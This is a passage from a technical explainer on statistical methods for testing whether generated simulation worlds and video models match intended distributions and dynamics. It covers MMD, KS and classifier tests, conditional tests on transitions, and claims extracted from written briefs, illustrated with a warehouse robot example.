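| Dark warehouse | 2% | 10% | −8 points |

With 500 worlds in each sample and exactly these shares, the chi-square statistic is zero for site alone and for lighting alone. For the six combinations of site and lighting, it is 80.2 with five degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻¹⁴).

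It is more practical for the company to list the few pairs of features that matter for the robot, and to run one test on all the features together, than to test every combination. Forty features form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and testing all the pairs alone would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.000064. Many combinations would also contain too few worlds to test.

Pullu and colleagues measured this weakness on 20 simulated data streams from five families, in which the relationship between the features and a class label changes but the distribution of the features stays the same. Kernel tests and tests on random projections detected the change in all five families. KS with a Bonferroni correction missed it in two. Tests of one feature at a time missed it in four, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a fault in the program that generated the streams.

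### What comparisons of detectors found

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early broad comparison of methods for detecting such shifts. They used two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered part of the data in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. They varied the share of affected images and the sample size, and repeated each comparison on five random splits. Every method except a raw-pixel baseline first reduced the images to a shorter description. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the shifts.

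| Description and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities of an image classifier, KS with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained neural network, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the two samples | 21% | 51% | 67% |

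The image classifier in the first row was trained to name the digit or object in a picture, and the KS tests compared its ten output probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with such a heavy correction did about as well as MMD on average. However, the results varied widely between shifts. The shift closest to a wrong mix of sites removed only some images of one class, and the best KS method detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. A company that can label the site in each world should test the labels directly, since 100 labelled worlds were enough to detect a halved share of warehouses with 88% power.

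Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of this study, and their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.053 on average. On raw pixels, with 1,000 images, MMD detected missing classes of digits in 60% of cases, while the KS tests detected them in at most 27%. Rabanser and colleagues had found that KS detected the same type of shift better than MMD when each used its best description, so which test does better can depend on the description. *MAGDiff* (2023) ran KS tests on a description taken from a network's internal activations and detected noise in digits with fewer images than its baseline.

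The classifier test did better in later work on medical images. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) studied a problem close to a wrong mix, in which the images in the second sample are all normal but come from one subgroup. With 100 retinal photographs per sample, a classifier test always detected a sample made up only of lower-quality pictures, while MMD with a learned kernel detected it 22% of the time. The classifier test also beat KS tests on the outputs of a diagnostic model.

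Rabanser and colleagues trained their classifier on half of the sample they were testing, so a sample of 100 left little to learn from. Koch and colleagues had a separate training set of 78,126 photographs. When they cut it to 1%, closer to the number of scans the robot company has, the classifier test still detected the change in quality 72% of the time, against 14% for MMD and 3% for KS. This is encouraging for the company, but Koch and colleagues drew their test sample entirely from one subgroup, which is a much larger difference than a shortfall in warehouses.

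The best test depends on the kind of difference, as Ribero and colleagues found for kernel tests. In *ASK-NN* (2026), MMD and a classical test of means had the most power on Gaussian samples with different means, but the paper's own nearest-neighbour test had the most power when the variances differed. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues found that tests on a diagnostic model's outputs were much better than tests on image features at detecting a change in how common a disease was. Tests on image features were better at detecting a change of scanner. With 250 mammogram exams, they detected at least 80% of scanner changes, unless the features came from an untrained network, while the output tests detected 25%.

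Roschewitz and colleagues use this split to identify what has changed. For the robot company, which can label sites, their procedure would work as follows:

1. Test the scans against the generated worlds, and continue only if the test rejects.
2. Estimate the generator's site shares, say 55% homes, 35% offices and 10% warehouses.
3. Resample the scans to match those shares. From 250 homes, 150 offices and 100 warehouses, the company could keep 236, 150 and 43.
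4. Test again. If the difference has gone, the company attributes it to the shares. If it persists, the worlds also differ within sites.

The second test uses fewer scans, so it may miss a difference within sites. Roschewitz and colleagues also use the model's outputs to decide whether the shares have changed, which can be checked directly when the sites are labelled.

### One-dimensional tests on many directions

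A compromise between testing single features and testing everything at once is to combine the features into one number in many different ways. Suppose the company gives each world one point for being dark and one for being a warehouse. Under the intended mix, 72% of worlds score 0, 26% score 1 and 2% score 2. The generator produces 80%, 10% and 10%. The sum shows the generator's error, which neither feature shows alone.

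The sliced Wasserstein distance does this systematically. The Wasserstein distance between two samples of numbers is the smallest average distance the items must move to turn one sample into the other. For samples of equal size, it is the average gap between items of the same rank after sorting both samples. In the example, 8% of the worlds have to move from 1 to 0 and another 8% from 1 to 2, so the distance is 0.16. The sliced version projects every description onto many random directions, computes the distance along each and averages the results. A permutation test can then supply the threshold.

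Energy distance compares all the features together without projections or a bandwidth. It is twice the average distance between a reference world and a generated one, minus the average distance within each of the two samples. For the earlier homes with 1, 2 and 3 rooms against 3, 4 and 5, this gives 2 × 2 − 4/3 − 4/3 = 1.33. Energy distance is MMD with the kernel −d, where d is the distance between two descriptions. If average distances are finite, it is zero only when the distributions are equal.

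Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, compared one-dimensional and multivariate tests for checking generative models in physics. They distorted a reference distribution in seven ways, each controlled by a number ε, and recorded the smallest ε that each test could detect. One distribution was a mixture of five Gaussian clusters with 20 features, and each sample had 50,000 observations. The average of the KS statistics over the 20 features detected shifted means at an ε of 0.005, while sliced Wasserstein, sliced KS, MMD and the Fréchet distance needed 0.036 to 0.058. Grossi and colleagues suggest that KS does well on clusters because a small change in their relative sizes moves the cumulative shares a lot. This would help a company checking the mix of sites, which would also form clusters.

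Another distortion shuffled the values of each feature among a fraction of the observations, independently of the other features. This preserves each feature's distribution but disrupts the dependence between features. The Fréchet distance detected the distortion with 0.6% of observations shuffled, MMD with 1.7% and sliced Wasserstein with 2.2%. The averaged KS test could not detect it even when every observation was shuffled.

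The simpler tests were faster. In this case, setting the threshold took under six minutes for sliced Wasserstein and nearly four hours for MMD. The study provides limited evidence about MMD because it used a polynomial kernel that cannot detect every difference, and about small samples because every sample had at least 10,000 observations.

### Finding the worlds that show the difference

Even after a test on all the features, designers can use the witness function, the one that gives MMD its largest gap, to find out which worlds are responsible. Up to a scaling factor, its estimate is

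w(z) = (1/m) Σ k(z, xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ k(z, yⱼ),

which is the average similarity of a world z to the m reference worlds minus its average similarity to the n generated ones. It is positive where the reference sample has excess mass and negative where the generated sample does.

If the kernel is 1 for two worlds with the same site and lighting and 0 otherwise, w(z) is the difference in shares, shown in the last column of the table above. It is +0.08 for lit warehouses and −0.08 for dark ones. In the room-count example, with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, w(z) is 0.53 for homes with one room, 0.49 for two, 0 for three, −0.49 for four and −0.53 for five.

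Designers compute the function from half of the worlds and use it to score the other half, because each world is perfectly similar to itself and would distort its own score if it were used for both. The reference worlds with the highest scores are of kinds the generator makes too rarely, and the generated worlds with the lowest scores are of kinds it makes too often.

Other tests can also show where two samples differ. Grossi and colleagues point out that KS, Wasserstein and MMD can all be written as the largest gap between two averages over some class of functions. For KS, each function equals 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it, so the function with the largest gap identifies a cut-off, which was 80 cm for the aisles. In a classifier test, the estimated probability can be used in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues ranked images by this probability and inspected those with the most confident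 predictions. They also looked for the images whose removal would raise the p-value most, but the results were unremarkable.

A test unexpectedly rejected the original split of the handwritten digits into training and test sets, which ought to be random. Many of the images that their classifier ranked as most indicative of the difference were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test on each pixel of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold does not correct for choosing the sixes from ten digits after looking at the data, but the p-value is small enough to survive that correction too. They judged the difference harmless to a digit classifier.

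### Describing differences in words

Someone still has to work out what the highest-scoring worlds have in common, and it is easy to see a false pattern in twenty pictures. A language model can propose descriptions of the difference, which designers then check on many more worlds. Zhong and colleagues did this for collections of text in 2022. On 54 tasks, their best system produced a description similar to a human one 76% of the time, compared with 7% for a smaller model they had not trained for this purpose.

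*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) extended the idea to images with a system called VisDiff. Its first stage, the proposer, captions a small random subset of images and uses a language model to generate candidate differences from the captions. The second stage, the ranker, computes the similarity between each candidate sentence's embedding and the embedding of every image in both full sets. It then scores the candidate by AUC, which measures how well this similarity separates the two sets.

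Success depends on how designers run the proposer. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports that VisDiff collects 30 candidates in three rounds of ten. The paper's own system produced meaningless proposals when prompted for 30 at once, so it switched to two rounds of 15. *RadDiff* (2026), which applies the method to X-rays and similar images, shows the proposer 20 images from each set.

The method's performance also depends on the images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to objects cropped from driving scenes and reports two scores for each benchmark, each out of 1. The image-based version scored 0.73 and 0.88 on images collected from the web, but 0.56 and 0.78 on a benchmark filtered by annotations. Designers should therefore treat the output as a list of suggestions.

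A high rank doesn't establish a difference, because the ranker scores the same images that the proposer saw, and the best of 30 candidates will look good partly by chance. To control the error rate, the company can split its scans and generated worlds in half, let the proposer use one half, and test the 30 candidates on the other with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/30 = 0.0017. For example, if the candidate "a warehouse with the lights off" fits 5 of 250 held-out scans and 25 of 250 held-out generated worlds, the chi-square p-value is about 0.0002, which is below the threshold.

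If dark warehouses make up 10% of the generated worlds, a random sample of 20 will contain none 12% of the time, and a proposer given that sample will miss them. The company can instead give the proposer the worlds with the most extreme witness scores, as long as it doesn't use the held-out half to choose them. The ranker can also fail. If its embedding barely reflects aisle width, a correct sentence about narrow aisles will rank near the bottom. Measuring the feature in the simulator, or having a judge model answer yes or no for each world, may work better, though judge models also make errors.

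### Repairing the mix

If only the shares are wrong, the company can reweight the worlds it already has, giving each one a weight equal to its kind's intended share divided by its generated share. If the generated worlds are 55% homes, 35% offices and 10% warehouses, the weights are 0.91, 0.86 and 2, and the agent trains on each warehouse about twice as often as on each home. Uneven weights make averages less precise, so 1,000 worlds weighted this way give averages about as precise as 900 unweighted ones. When there are no labels, the weights can come from a classifier's estimated density ratio, but if the classifier has learned to recognise the renderer, it will give higher weights to worlds that merely look like scans.

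Filtering reaches the same mix by discarding the surplus. Out of 1,000 generated worlds, the company would keep all 100 warehouses, 250 of the 550 homes and 150 of the 350 offices, or half the total. Filtering makes sense when generating worlds takes much less compute than training on them.

Neither method can supply a kind of world that the generator never makes. If every generated home is lit, the company has to change the prompts or the generator, for instance by explicitly requesting homes at night. The same applies when worlds differ within a site, for instance if every warehouse aisle is too narrow. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for changed shares can make a diagnostic model's predictions much less reliable if the real cause is a change in the images.

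After any repair, the company should rerun the tests, including the test on combinations, on newly generated worlds. It used the old worlds to choose the repair, so testing on them would make the repair look better than it is. A prompt that adds "at night" to a fifth of the home requests might also change the furniture, or produce dark homes that all share one floor plan.

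## Testing how worlds respond to actions

Most of the tests described so far compare worlds before the robot acts, so a generator can pass them and still train the robot badly. For example, two generators may produce the same opening view of a forklift approaching a warehouse crossing but differ in what the forklift does when the robot beeps.

### What pooled data can hide

Let s be the state of a world at some moment, a the robot's action, and s′ the state that follows. The conditional distribution p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state for that start and that action. Designers observe it only through transitions, which are triples (s, a, s′), and the frequency of a triple has two factors:

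p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) × p(s′ | s, a).

The factor p(s, a) reflects where the robot goes and what it tries there. Only p(s′ | s, a) describes how the world responds.

Suppose the company logs what happens at crossings in real warehouses and in the worlds of two generators.

| | Robot beeps | Forklift stops after a beep | Forklift stops after silence | Forklift stops overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
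| Real warehouses | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Generator A | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Generator B | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |

Generator A has the forklift's reactions backwards, but a test on how often forklifts stop does not detect this, however many crossings the company logs. Generator B has the right reactions, but the same test rejects it because the robot beeped more often there. Adding the action to the record lets the test detect generator A's error, since "beep, then stop" makes up 45% of real crossings and only 5% of generator A's. The test still rejects generator B, where "beep, then stop" makes up 72% of crossings.

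The company can avoid both errors by controlling the starts and the actions. If it stages the same approaches in both places and has the robot beep at random half the time, p(s, a) is the same in both samples, so any difference between the transitions must come from the responses. An ordinary MMD or classifier test on whole transitions is then enough.

### Repeating one action many times

The strictest form of this design repeats a single action from a single starting point. In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven video models rather than interactive worlds. Each model receives an image and an instruction, such as to flick a coin once, and generates a short video of what follows.

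The benchmark has 50 scenarios. In 25 of them, which involve tossing, spinning, routing or drawing objects, the outcome probabilities follow from symmetry or counting. The other 25, such as a bowling ball rolled at seven pins, involve collisions, unstable arrangements, animals or people, and changing materials. Pu and colleagues could list the possible outcomes of these scenarios but could not justify any probabilities for them.

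Each model generated 50 videos per scenario from the same image and instruction, for 27,500 videos in all. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled each video's ending with an outcome from the list or marked that it could not assign one. A scenario counted only if at least 20 of its 50 videos received an outcome label.

When the probabilities are known, the score is 100 times the total variation distance between the observed and correct frequencies. A model that splits two outcomes 70/30 when the correct split is 50/50 scores 20. When the probabilities are unknown, the score is coverage, the percentage of possible outcomes that appeared at least once.

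| Model | Distance from known probabilities (lower is better) | Scenes scored | Coverage of possible outcomes | Scenes scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super I2V | 20.5 | 80% | 55.2% | 92% |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68% | 48.7% | 92% |
| Wan2.2 | 26.3 | 64% | 63.4% | 92% |
| Wan2.7 | 26.3 | 92% | 50.0% | 96% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 71.7% | 72% |
| LTX-2.5 | 30.2 | 60% | 57.4% | 88% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 50.9% | 84% |
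| Kling 3 Std. | 34.9 | 92% | 52.8% | 88% |
| Veo3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88% | 41.8% | 100% |
| LingBot-Video-MoE | 41.8 | 72% | 58.8% | 100% |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47.1% | 100% |

Each average covers only the scenes that a model passed, so the rows are not directly comparable. The distance for LTX-2.3 covers only six of the 25 scenes. Even the best model, Cosmos 3 Super I2V, is on average about as far off as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time instead of 50%. Five of its 25 scenes had too few readable videos to score.

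For a fair coin and 50 videos, the standard error of the share of heads is √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071. A result of 35 heads is 0.20 away from one half, or about 2.8 standard errors, and a fair coin would land that far away by chance less than 1% of the time. Even a perfect model would usually score above zero, because the share of heads is rarely exactly one half. A fair coin flipped 50 times scores about 5.6 on average. With only 20 readable videos the average is 8.8, and for a fair die rolled 50 times it is about 12.6, so scores from scenes with different numbers of outcomes are not comparable.

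Pu and colleagues made this correction for the whole benchmark by replacing every model's outcomes with random draws from the correct probabilities, keeping the same scenes and sample sizes. The simulated scores averaged 8.33, and 99% of the simulated averages were below 9.22, while the eleven models averaged 31.2. Judge errors may account for part of the remaining gap, since the judge agreed with a human panel on 81.3% of the videos that both could label clearly.

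Coverage depends more on the number of videos than the distance from the known probabilities does. An outcome with a 2% probability is missing from 50 videos 36% of the time, so its absence is poor evidence that a model cannot produce it. When Pu and colleagues doubled the number of videos for four models, coverage kept rising for three of them, while the distance hardly changed.

### Responding to the right part of the scene

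Pu and colleagues also built eight pairs of scenes to test what the models react to. In some pairs, the difference between the scenes changes the physics. A pencil balanced upright should fall left half the time, and one already leaning left should always fall left. In Wan2.2's readable videos, the upright pencil fell left 33% of the time and the leaning one 59%, a shift in the right direction but far too small. Other models also reacted too little, and some shifted the wrong way. In other pairs, the only difference is an irrelevant cue, such as a sign suggesting an outcome beside a Galton board, where a ball bounces down through rows of pegs. The sign cannot affect the ball, yet several models shifted much of their probability to different outcomes when it appeared. Similarly, a poster on the wall of a generated warehouse might change which way the forklift turns.

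The obvious fix is to change the training data. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Wan2.2 on 2,000 pencil videos each, varying only the share of videos in which the pencil falls left.

| Left falls in the extra training videos | Upright pencil falls left | Leaning pencil falls left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
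| Correct answer | 50% | 100% |

Every change moved both pencils in the same direction, so no copy got both right. Reweighting can correct the mix of sites, but here it changed how often an outcome occurred overall without making it occur in the right situations.

Prompts gave more control. When Pu and colleagues wrote a desired outcome into each instruction, with the outcomes in the correct proportions, the distance for Cosmos 3 Super I2V fell from 20.5 to 12.8, and three other models also improved. But the four models produced the requested outcome only 37.6% to 58.1% of the time. The method also requires someone to know the right outcome probabilities for every start and action, and the generator is supposed to supply those.

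### A verdict for each scene

A distance does not show whether a particular scene is wrong, so *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) ran a significance test for each combination of six video models and nine scenes with known probabilities, using 32 videos per combination. Each test compared the chi-square statistic with its values in 50,000 samples drawn from the correct probabilities, because the standard chi-square table is unreliable when expected counts are small. In 32 spins of a European roulette wheel, for example, the ball should land on green only 0.86 times on average.

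Of the 44 combinations with enough readable videos, 28 remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. In the most extreme case, Veo 3.1 made the die land on the same face in all 32 videos. Sadeghi and colleagues stress that the other 16 results are inconclusive. For example, SeeDance 2.0 sent a ball down one side of a symmetric fork in 22 of 32 videos (p = 0.051). With so few videos, a test would miss a true 70/30 split about half the time.

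They also show how to get reference probabilities when symmetry is not enough. For a double pendulum, they simulated many copies whose release angles differed by about half a degree, which is too little to see in the opening image. The simulations confirmed that the outer weight ends up on each side about half the time. A designer with a trusted physics engine could do the same for a falling box.

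### When the starts differ

The robot company has no formula for how forklifts respond and cannot stage the same approach 50 times in a customer's warehouse. In its logs, every approach is slightly different. A conditional two-sample test checks whether p(s′ | s, a) is the same in both samples, while allowing starting states and actions to occur at different frequencies.

Testing how worlds respond to actions is harder than an ordinary two-sample test. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* proves that when starting states vary continuously, a test that keeps its Type I error at 5% for all possible distributions has at most 5% power against any difference. This is because no starting state occurs twice. If a forklift stopped at a distance of 4.13 metres in a real warehouse and drove on at 4.14 metres in a generated one, the two worlds might respond differently, or both might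 switch from stopping to driving on between those distances. A usable test has to assume that similar starting states lead to similar outcomes, or make an equally restrictive assumption.

One approach is to reweight one sample until its starts and actions match the other's. Each generated transition gets a weight equal to the density of its pair (s, a) in the real logs divided by the density in the generated ones. For generator B, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for crossings with a beep and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for silent ones. The weighted share of crossings where the forklift stops is then 0.625 × 0.72 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 50%, the same as in real warehouses, so the false alarm disappears. The company can run a weighted MMD or classifier test on the full transitions. With these weights, 1,000 crossings give only about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. The method fails if the robot never beeps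 in one of the samples. The company also has to estimate the weights, and errors in them can look like differences in the responses.

Another approach is to test whether the sample label helps predict the outcome once the start and action are known, which statisticians call a conditional independence test. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* shows that any such test can be used for this, after a small random adjustment to the sample sizes. Both approaches give a single result for all starts together. The method in *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) can instead compare the two conditional distributions at a particular start, which would help the company find the distances at which the forklift reacts wrongly.

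### Classifiers trained on transitions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have a related tool. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train an agent in a simulator whose dynamics differ from those of its target environment. They train two classifiers to tell target transitions from simulated ones. One sees the start, the action and the next state, and the other sees only the start and the action. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's gives

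Δ = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_sim(s′ | s, a).

With equal numbers of real crossings and crossings from generator B, the odds that a "beep, then stop" crossing is real are 0.45/0.72 = 0.625. The odds given only the beep are the same, 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so Δ is zero, as it should be. If forklifts in the generator stopped after only 45% of beeps, the full odds would rise to 0.45/0.36 = 1.25. That is twice the odds given only the beep, matching the ratio of 90% to 45%. A single classifier on full transitions would not have separated differences in how often the robot beeps from differences in how the forklift responds.

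Including the action in the test is just as important. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues used a grid with one cell where the effects of "up" and "down" were swapped between the simulator and the target. The data came from an agent that moved at random, so the next states, pooled over actions, had the same distribution in both. An earlier method whose classifier ignores the action succeeded in 0% of trials, while the two-classifier method succeeded in 80%.

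Eysenbach and colleagues add Δ to the agent's reward to penalise moves that work only in the simulator. On three of four simulated robot tasks, their agents matched or surpassed agents trained directly in the target environment, with five to ten times less experience there. A small mismatch can matter a great deal because training can push an agent towards the transitions that the simulator gets wrong, even if they are rare in data from an untrained agent. In one task, a robot arm had a joint that was broken in the target environment but not in the simulator. During the first 100,000 steps, when training ignored Δ, the agent's average Δ fell steadily as it learned to rely on that joint. The company should therefore repeat its tests with data from the trained robot.

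To turn Δ into a test, the company could average it over held-out real transitions. To find a threshold, it would have to shuffle labels only among transitions with the same action and nearly the same start, because shuffling them freely would also test whether the starts and actions match.

### Tuning a simulator with a distance

Developers also use distances between distributions to improve a simulator. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*. Simulated and real runs are hard to match moment by moment because small errors build up and the runs drift apart. Restarting the simulator from each recorded state would avoid the drift, but Spot's own sensors do not measure everything a restart requires, such as body height.

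Miller and colleagues instead compared runs as collections of measurements:

1. They ran four command sequences on the real robot, five times each, and recorded joint positions, joint velocities and the controller's actions.
2. They gave simulated robots the same commands and computed the Wasserstein distance and MMD between real and simulated measurements for each sequence.
3. A search algorithm adjusted eight simulator parameters, two for joint friction and six for the limits on torque and speed, to reduce the average distance. It ran for 100 rounds of ten candidate settings.
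4. They trained a new controller in the tuned simulator.

The new controller ran at 5.2 metres per second on the real robot, against 3.7 for a controller trained without the tuning and 1.6 for the one that ships with Spot. The gain is large, but Miller and colleagues also made minor changes to the reward, and they did not compare these distances with a simpler measure of fit. Both trained controllers still swung their legs too slowly, because the simulator had no limit on electrical power and none of the eight parameters could represent one.

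Miller and colleagues needed only a score, but their design would also support a test. Five real and five simulated runs of the same sequence allow 252 relabellings, so a permutation test with MMD could reach a p-value as low as 2/252, or about 0.008.

*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten et al., 2025) applies the idea to simulators written by a language model. The language model proposes the code, a calibration step fits its numerical parameters to data, and the language model then tries again using a summary of the remaining errors. Calibration can use an evolutionary search that minimises a discrepancy such as MMD, or simulation-based inference, which estimates a probability distribution over the parameters.

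Their evaluation compares conditional distributions directly. From each held-out start, they draw next states from both the new simulator and the true system, compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, and average over starts. In a simulated hospital with limited beds, the distance was 199 for a transformer trained on the data, 102 for the language model's first attempt without calibration, 101 for G-Sim with evolutionary search and 5.24 for G-Sim with simulation-based inference. On a COVID-19 model, the same four methods scored 3.30, 1.17, 0.405 and 0.351. On a supply chain, G-Sim's average was also the lowest, but its wide 95% intervals included the transformer's score. Holt and colleagues could restart the true system from any state because it was a simulator they had written, but a company comparing its generator with real buildings cannot do this.

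### Kernels for whole trajectories

Some faults appear only over longer periods. A forklift might stop correctly at every beep but then never move again. To detect this, the company can treat each trajectory as one observation, as long as the same agent or the same commands produced both samples. A permutation test then has to shuffle whole trajectories, not single moments, just as it has to keep worlds that share a floor plan together.

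MMD needs only a kernel that compares two trajectories. The simplest choice is to join each trajectory's readings into one vector and use a Gaussian kernel, but the result then depends on how often the sensors record. Doubling the number of readings per second roughly doubles the squared distance between two trajectories, so a fixed bandwidth soon becomes too small and the test loses power. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (Wynne and Duncan, 2020) shows that, for a broad class of random curves with different means, power stops depending on the recording rate if the bandwidth grows suitably. If the squared bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of readings, the kernel approaches a function of the average squared gap between the two curves over time. The paper also studies tests that first reconstruct smooth curves from the readings, which is useful when the real robot and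 the simulator record at different moments. These kernels compare trajectories at matching times, so a forklift that stops two seconds late may look as different as one that does not stop.

The company may have one long log from each warehouse instead of many short runs. For such data, *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) estimates how quickly the dependence between moments in the log fades and adjusts the test accordingly. The test compares stationary distributions, which give the share of time that a system spends in each state over the long run. Two systems with different dynamics can have the same stationary distribution. For example, a forklift that circles the shelves clockwise spends the same time in each aisle as one that circles the other way, but a robot has to watch for them from opposite sides. The company can detect the difference by describing each moment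 with two successive positions instead of one.

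## Turning a written description into claims that can be tested

The tests described so far compare generated worlds with other worlds, logs or known probabilities. Many designers have only a written brief, but they can still test a generator by breaking the brief into separate claims and checking each one on generated worlds alone.

### From phrases to claims

Suppose the robot company's brief is this:

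> Half of the worlds should be homes, 30% offices and the rest warehouses. One world in ten should be dark. Every world needs a charging dock, and none may have an open stairwell. Warehouse aisles are 80 to 150 cm wide. Most homes are cluttered, and a few offices are crowded. The worlds should feel lived in.

| Phrase | What it yields | Test on generated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Half homes, 30% offices, the rest warehouses | Numbers: 50%, 30%, 20% | Chi-square test on the site counts |
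| One world in ten is dark | A number: 10% | Binomial test on the count of dark worlds |
| Every world has a charging dock | A number: 100% | One world without a dock refutes it |
| No open stairwells | A number: 0% | One stairwell refutes it |
| Aisles are 80 to 150 cm wide | A range for each aisle | Measure every aisle |
| Most homes are cluttered | A range: more than 50% of homes | One-sided binomial test |
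| A few offices are crowded | A range, once the designers decide what "a few" covers | One-sided test at each end |
| The worlds feel lived in | Nothing | None |

Even the phrases with numbers are not yet precise enough to test. The designers have to define "dark", for example as an average light level below 10 lux. They also have to decide whether "one in ten" applies to all worlds together or to each type of site, which is a stricter requirement. "Half of the worlds" could mean half of the training time instead, which matters if the robot finishes its errands faster in homes than in warehouses.

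The aisle-width requirement restricts each world but not the mix of worlds, so a generator that makes every aisle exactly 80 cm wide would meet it. To test "lived in", the designers would have to replace the phrase with visible signs, such as coats on hooks and dishes in the sink, which would cover only part of what they meant.

### Testing the claims

Suppose the company generates 200 worlds and finds 120 homes, 60 offices and 20 warehouses. It expected 100, 60 and 40, so the chi-square statistic is 20²/100 + 0²/60 + 20²/40 = 14, and the p-value is about 0.0009. The shortage of warehouses contributes 10 of the 14 points. If the company had generated only 50 worlds and found the same proportions (30 homes, 15 offices and 5 warehouses), the statistic would be 3.5 and the p-value about 0.17. The generator would be just as wrong, but the statistic would be smaller because, for fixed proportions,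 it grows in proportion to the number of worlds.

When a claim gives a range, the company tests against the nearest value that the range allows. Suppose the claim is "most homes are cluttered" and 48 of the 120 homes are. A generator that clutters half of its homes on average would produce 48 or fewer about 1.8% of the time, so the company can reject the claim. With seven claims to test, it should tighten the threshold for each, as it would for separate features.

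Finding one open stairwell disproves the claim that there are none, but no number of worlds without one proves it. If 1.5% of worlds had an open stairwell, a sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, a sample of 200 with no open stairwells therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1.5%. At that rate, a collection of 45,000 worlds would have about 670 with an open stairwell.

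### Checking worlds against the text one at a time

Some systems that build environments from text already extract claims automatically. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, describe one for agents that work with email, calendars and similar services through software tools. It proceeds in three stages:

1. A language model, the Parser, splits the user's request into actions, objects and constraints. A request to schedule a meeting might yield the action "create an event" and the constraint "do not delete existing events".
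2. A Generator writes the task, the tools, the starting data and the scoring rules.
3. A Validator checks that the environment is well formed and solvable and that it covers every item on the Parser's list. For an action, there must be a tool that performs it and a scoring rule that checks it. An object has to appear in the starting data, the task prompt or a scoring rubric, and a safety or scoring rule has to enforce each constraint.

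If an environment fails, the system regenerates it up to three times and then discards it. The Validator checks coverage against the Parser's list, not the original request, so it cannot detect when the Parser drops a phrase.

The list also cannot express frequencies. "Half of the worlds should be homes" is a claim about a collection, so no single world can satisfy or violate it. If a generator produced 200 valid homes and nothing else, every world would pass every check.

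Li and colleagues generated ten environments for each of 104 tasks in an existing human-written benchmark, 1,040 in total. Finance tasks therefore make up 13.5% of the new benchmark and memory tasks about 1%, the same shares as in the original. Quotas like these are a sensible way to match stated frequencies, and the robot company could request 100 homes, 60 offices and 40 warehouses. But quotas control only the requests, and a request for an office may produce something closer to a home.

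Within a category, the system cycles through the available actions to keep tasks varied. This pushes the actions towards equal shares, which may be far from how often people read, send and delete emails. The simulated services are also supposed to return errors or delays on 25% of requests. A log records these, so a binomial test could easily check the rate without a judge model. The test would be worth running because every model scored 100.0 for recovering from errors, and a run with no errors also gets full marks.

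AutoEnv, the pipeline that builds environments from themes, shows how much rewriting can improve a brief. Zhang and colleagues had a person review 25 themes and tell a language model what to make explicit. One theme described a dream with "strange rooms", in some of which physics behaves oddly, and a key that "might" exist. The revised version sets a limit of 40 steps, specifies that anti-gravity rooms swap the destinations of the red and blue doors, and places one key in a random room in each episode. Of the reviewed themes, 80% led to environments that passed all checks, compared with 60% of 75 themes without review. With so few themes, the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level (p is about 0.07).

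The revised theme puts the key in a random room, which can be tested. If "random" means equally likely, the key should appear in each of six rooms in about 100 of 600 episodes. The theme does not specify how many rooms should have anti-gravity, and it gives the size of an easy level as six rooms in one place and four to six in another. AutoEnv's checks for crashes, unreachable goals and near-random rewards would not detect a key that is always in room 3.

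### Labels from a judge model

To count dark worlds, the company needs a label for every world. If a script builds the worlds, it can often measure the light level directly. If a learned generator outputs only video, the company will probably use a judge model, which is a language or vision-language model that labels the properties of a generated world.

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge with yes-or-no labels. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of dark worlds that it labels dark, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of lit worlds that it labels lit. If 106 of 1,000 worlds are dark, a judge with an Se of 0.9 and an Sp of 0.95 labels about 95 of the dark worlds dark, but also about 45 of the 894 lit ones. It reports about 14% dark worlds when the true rate is 10.6%.

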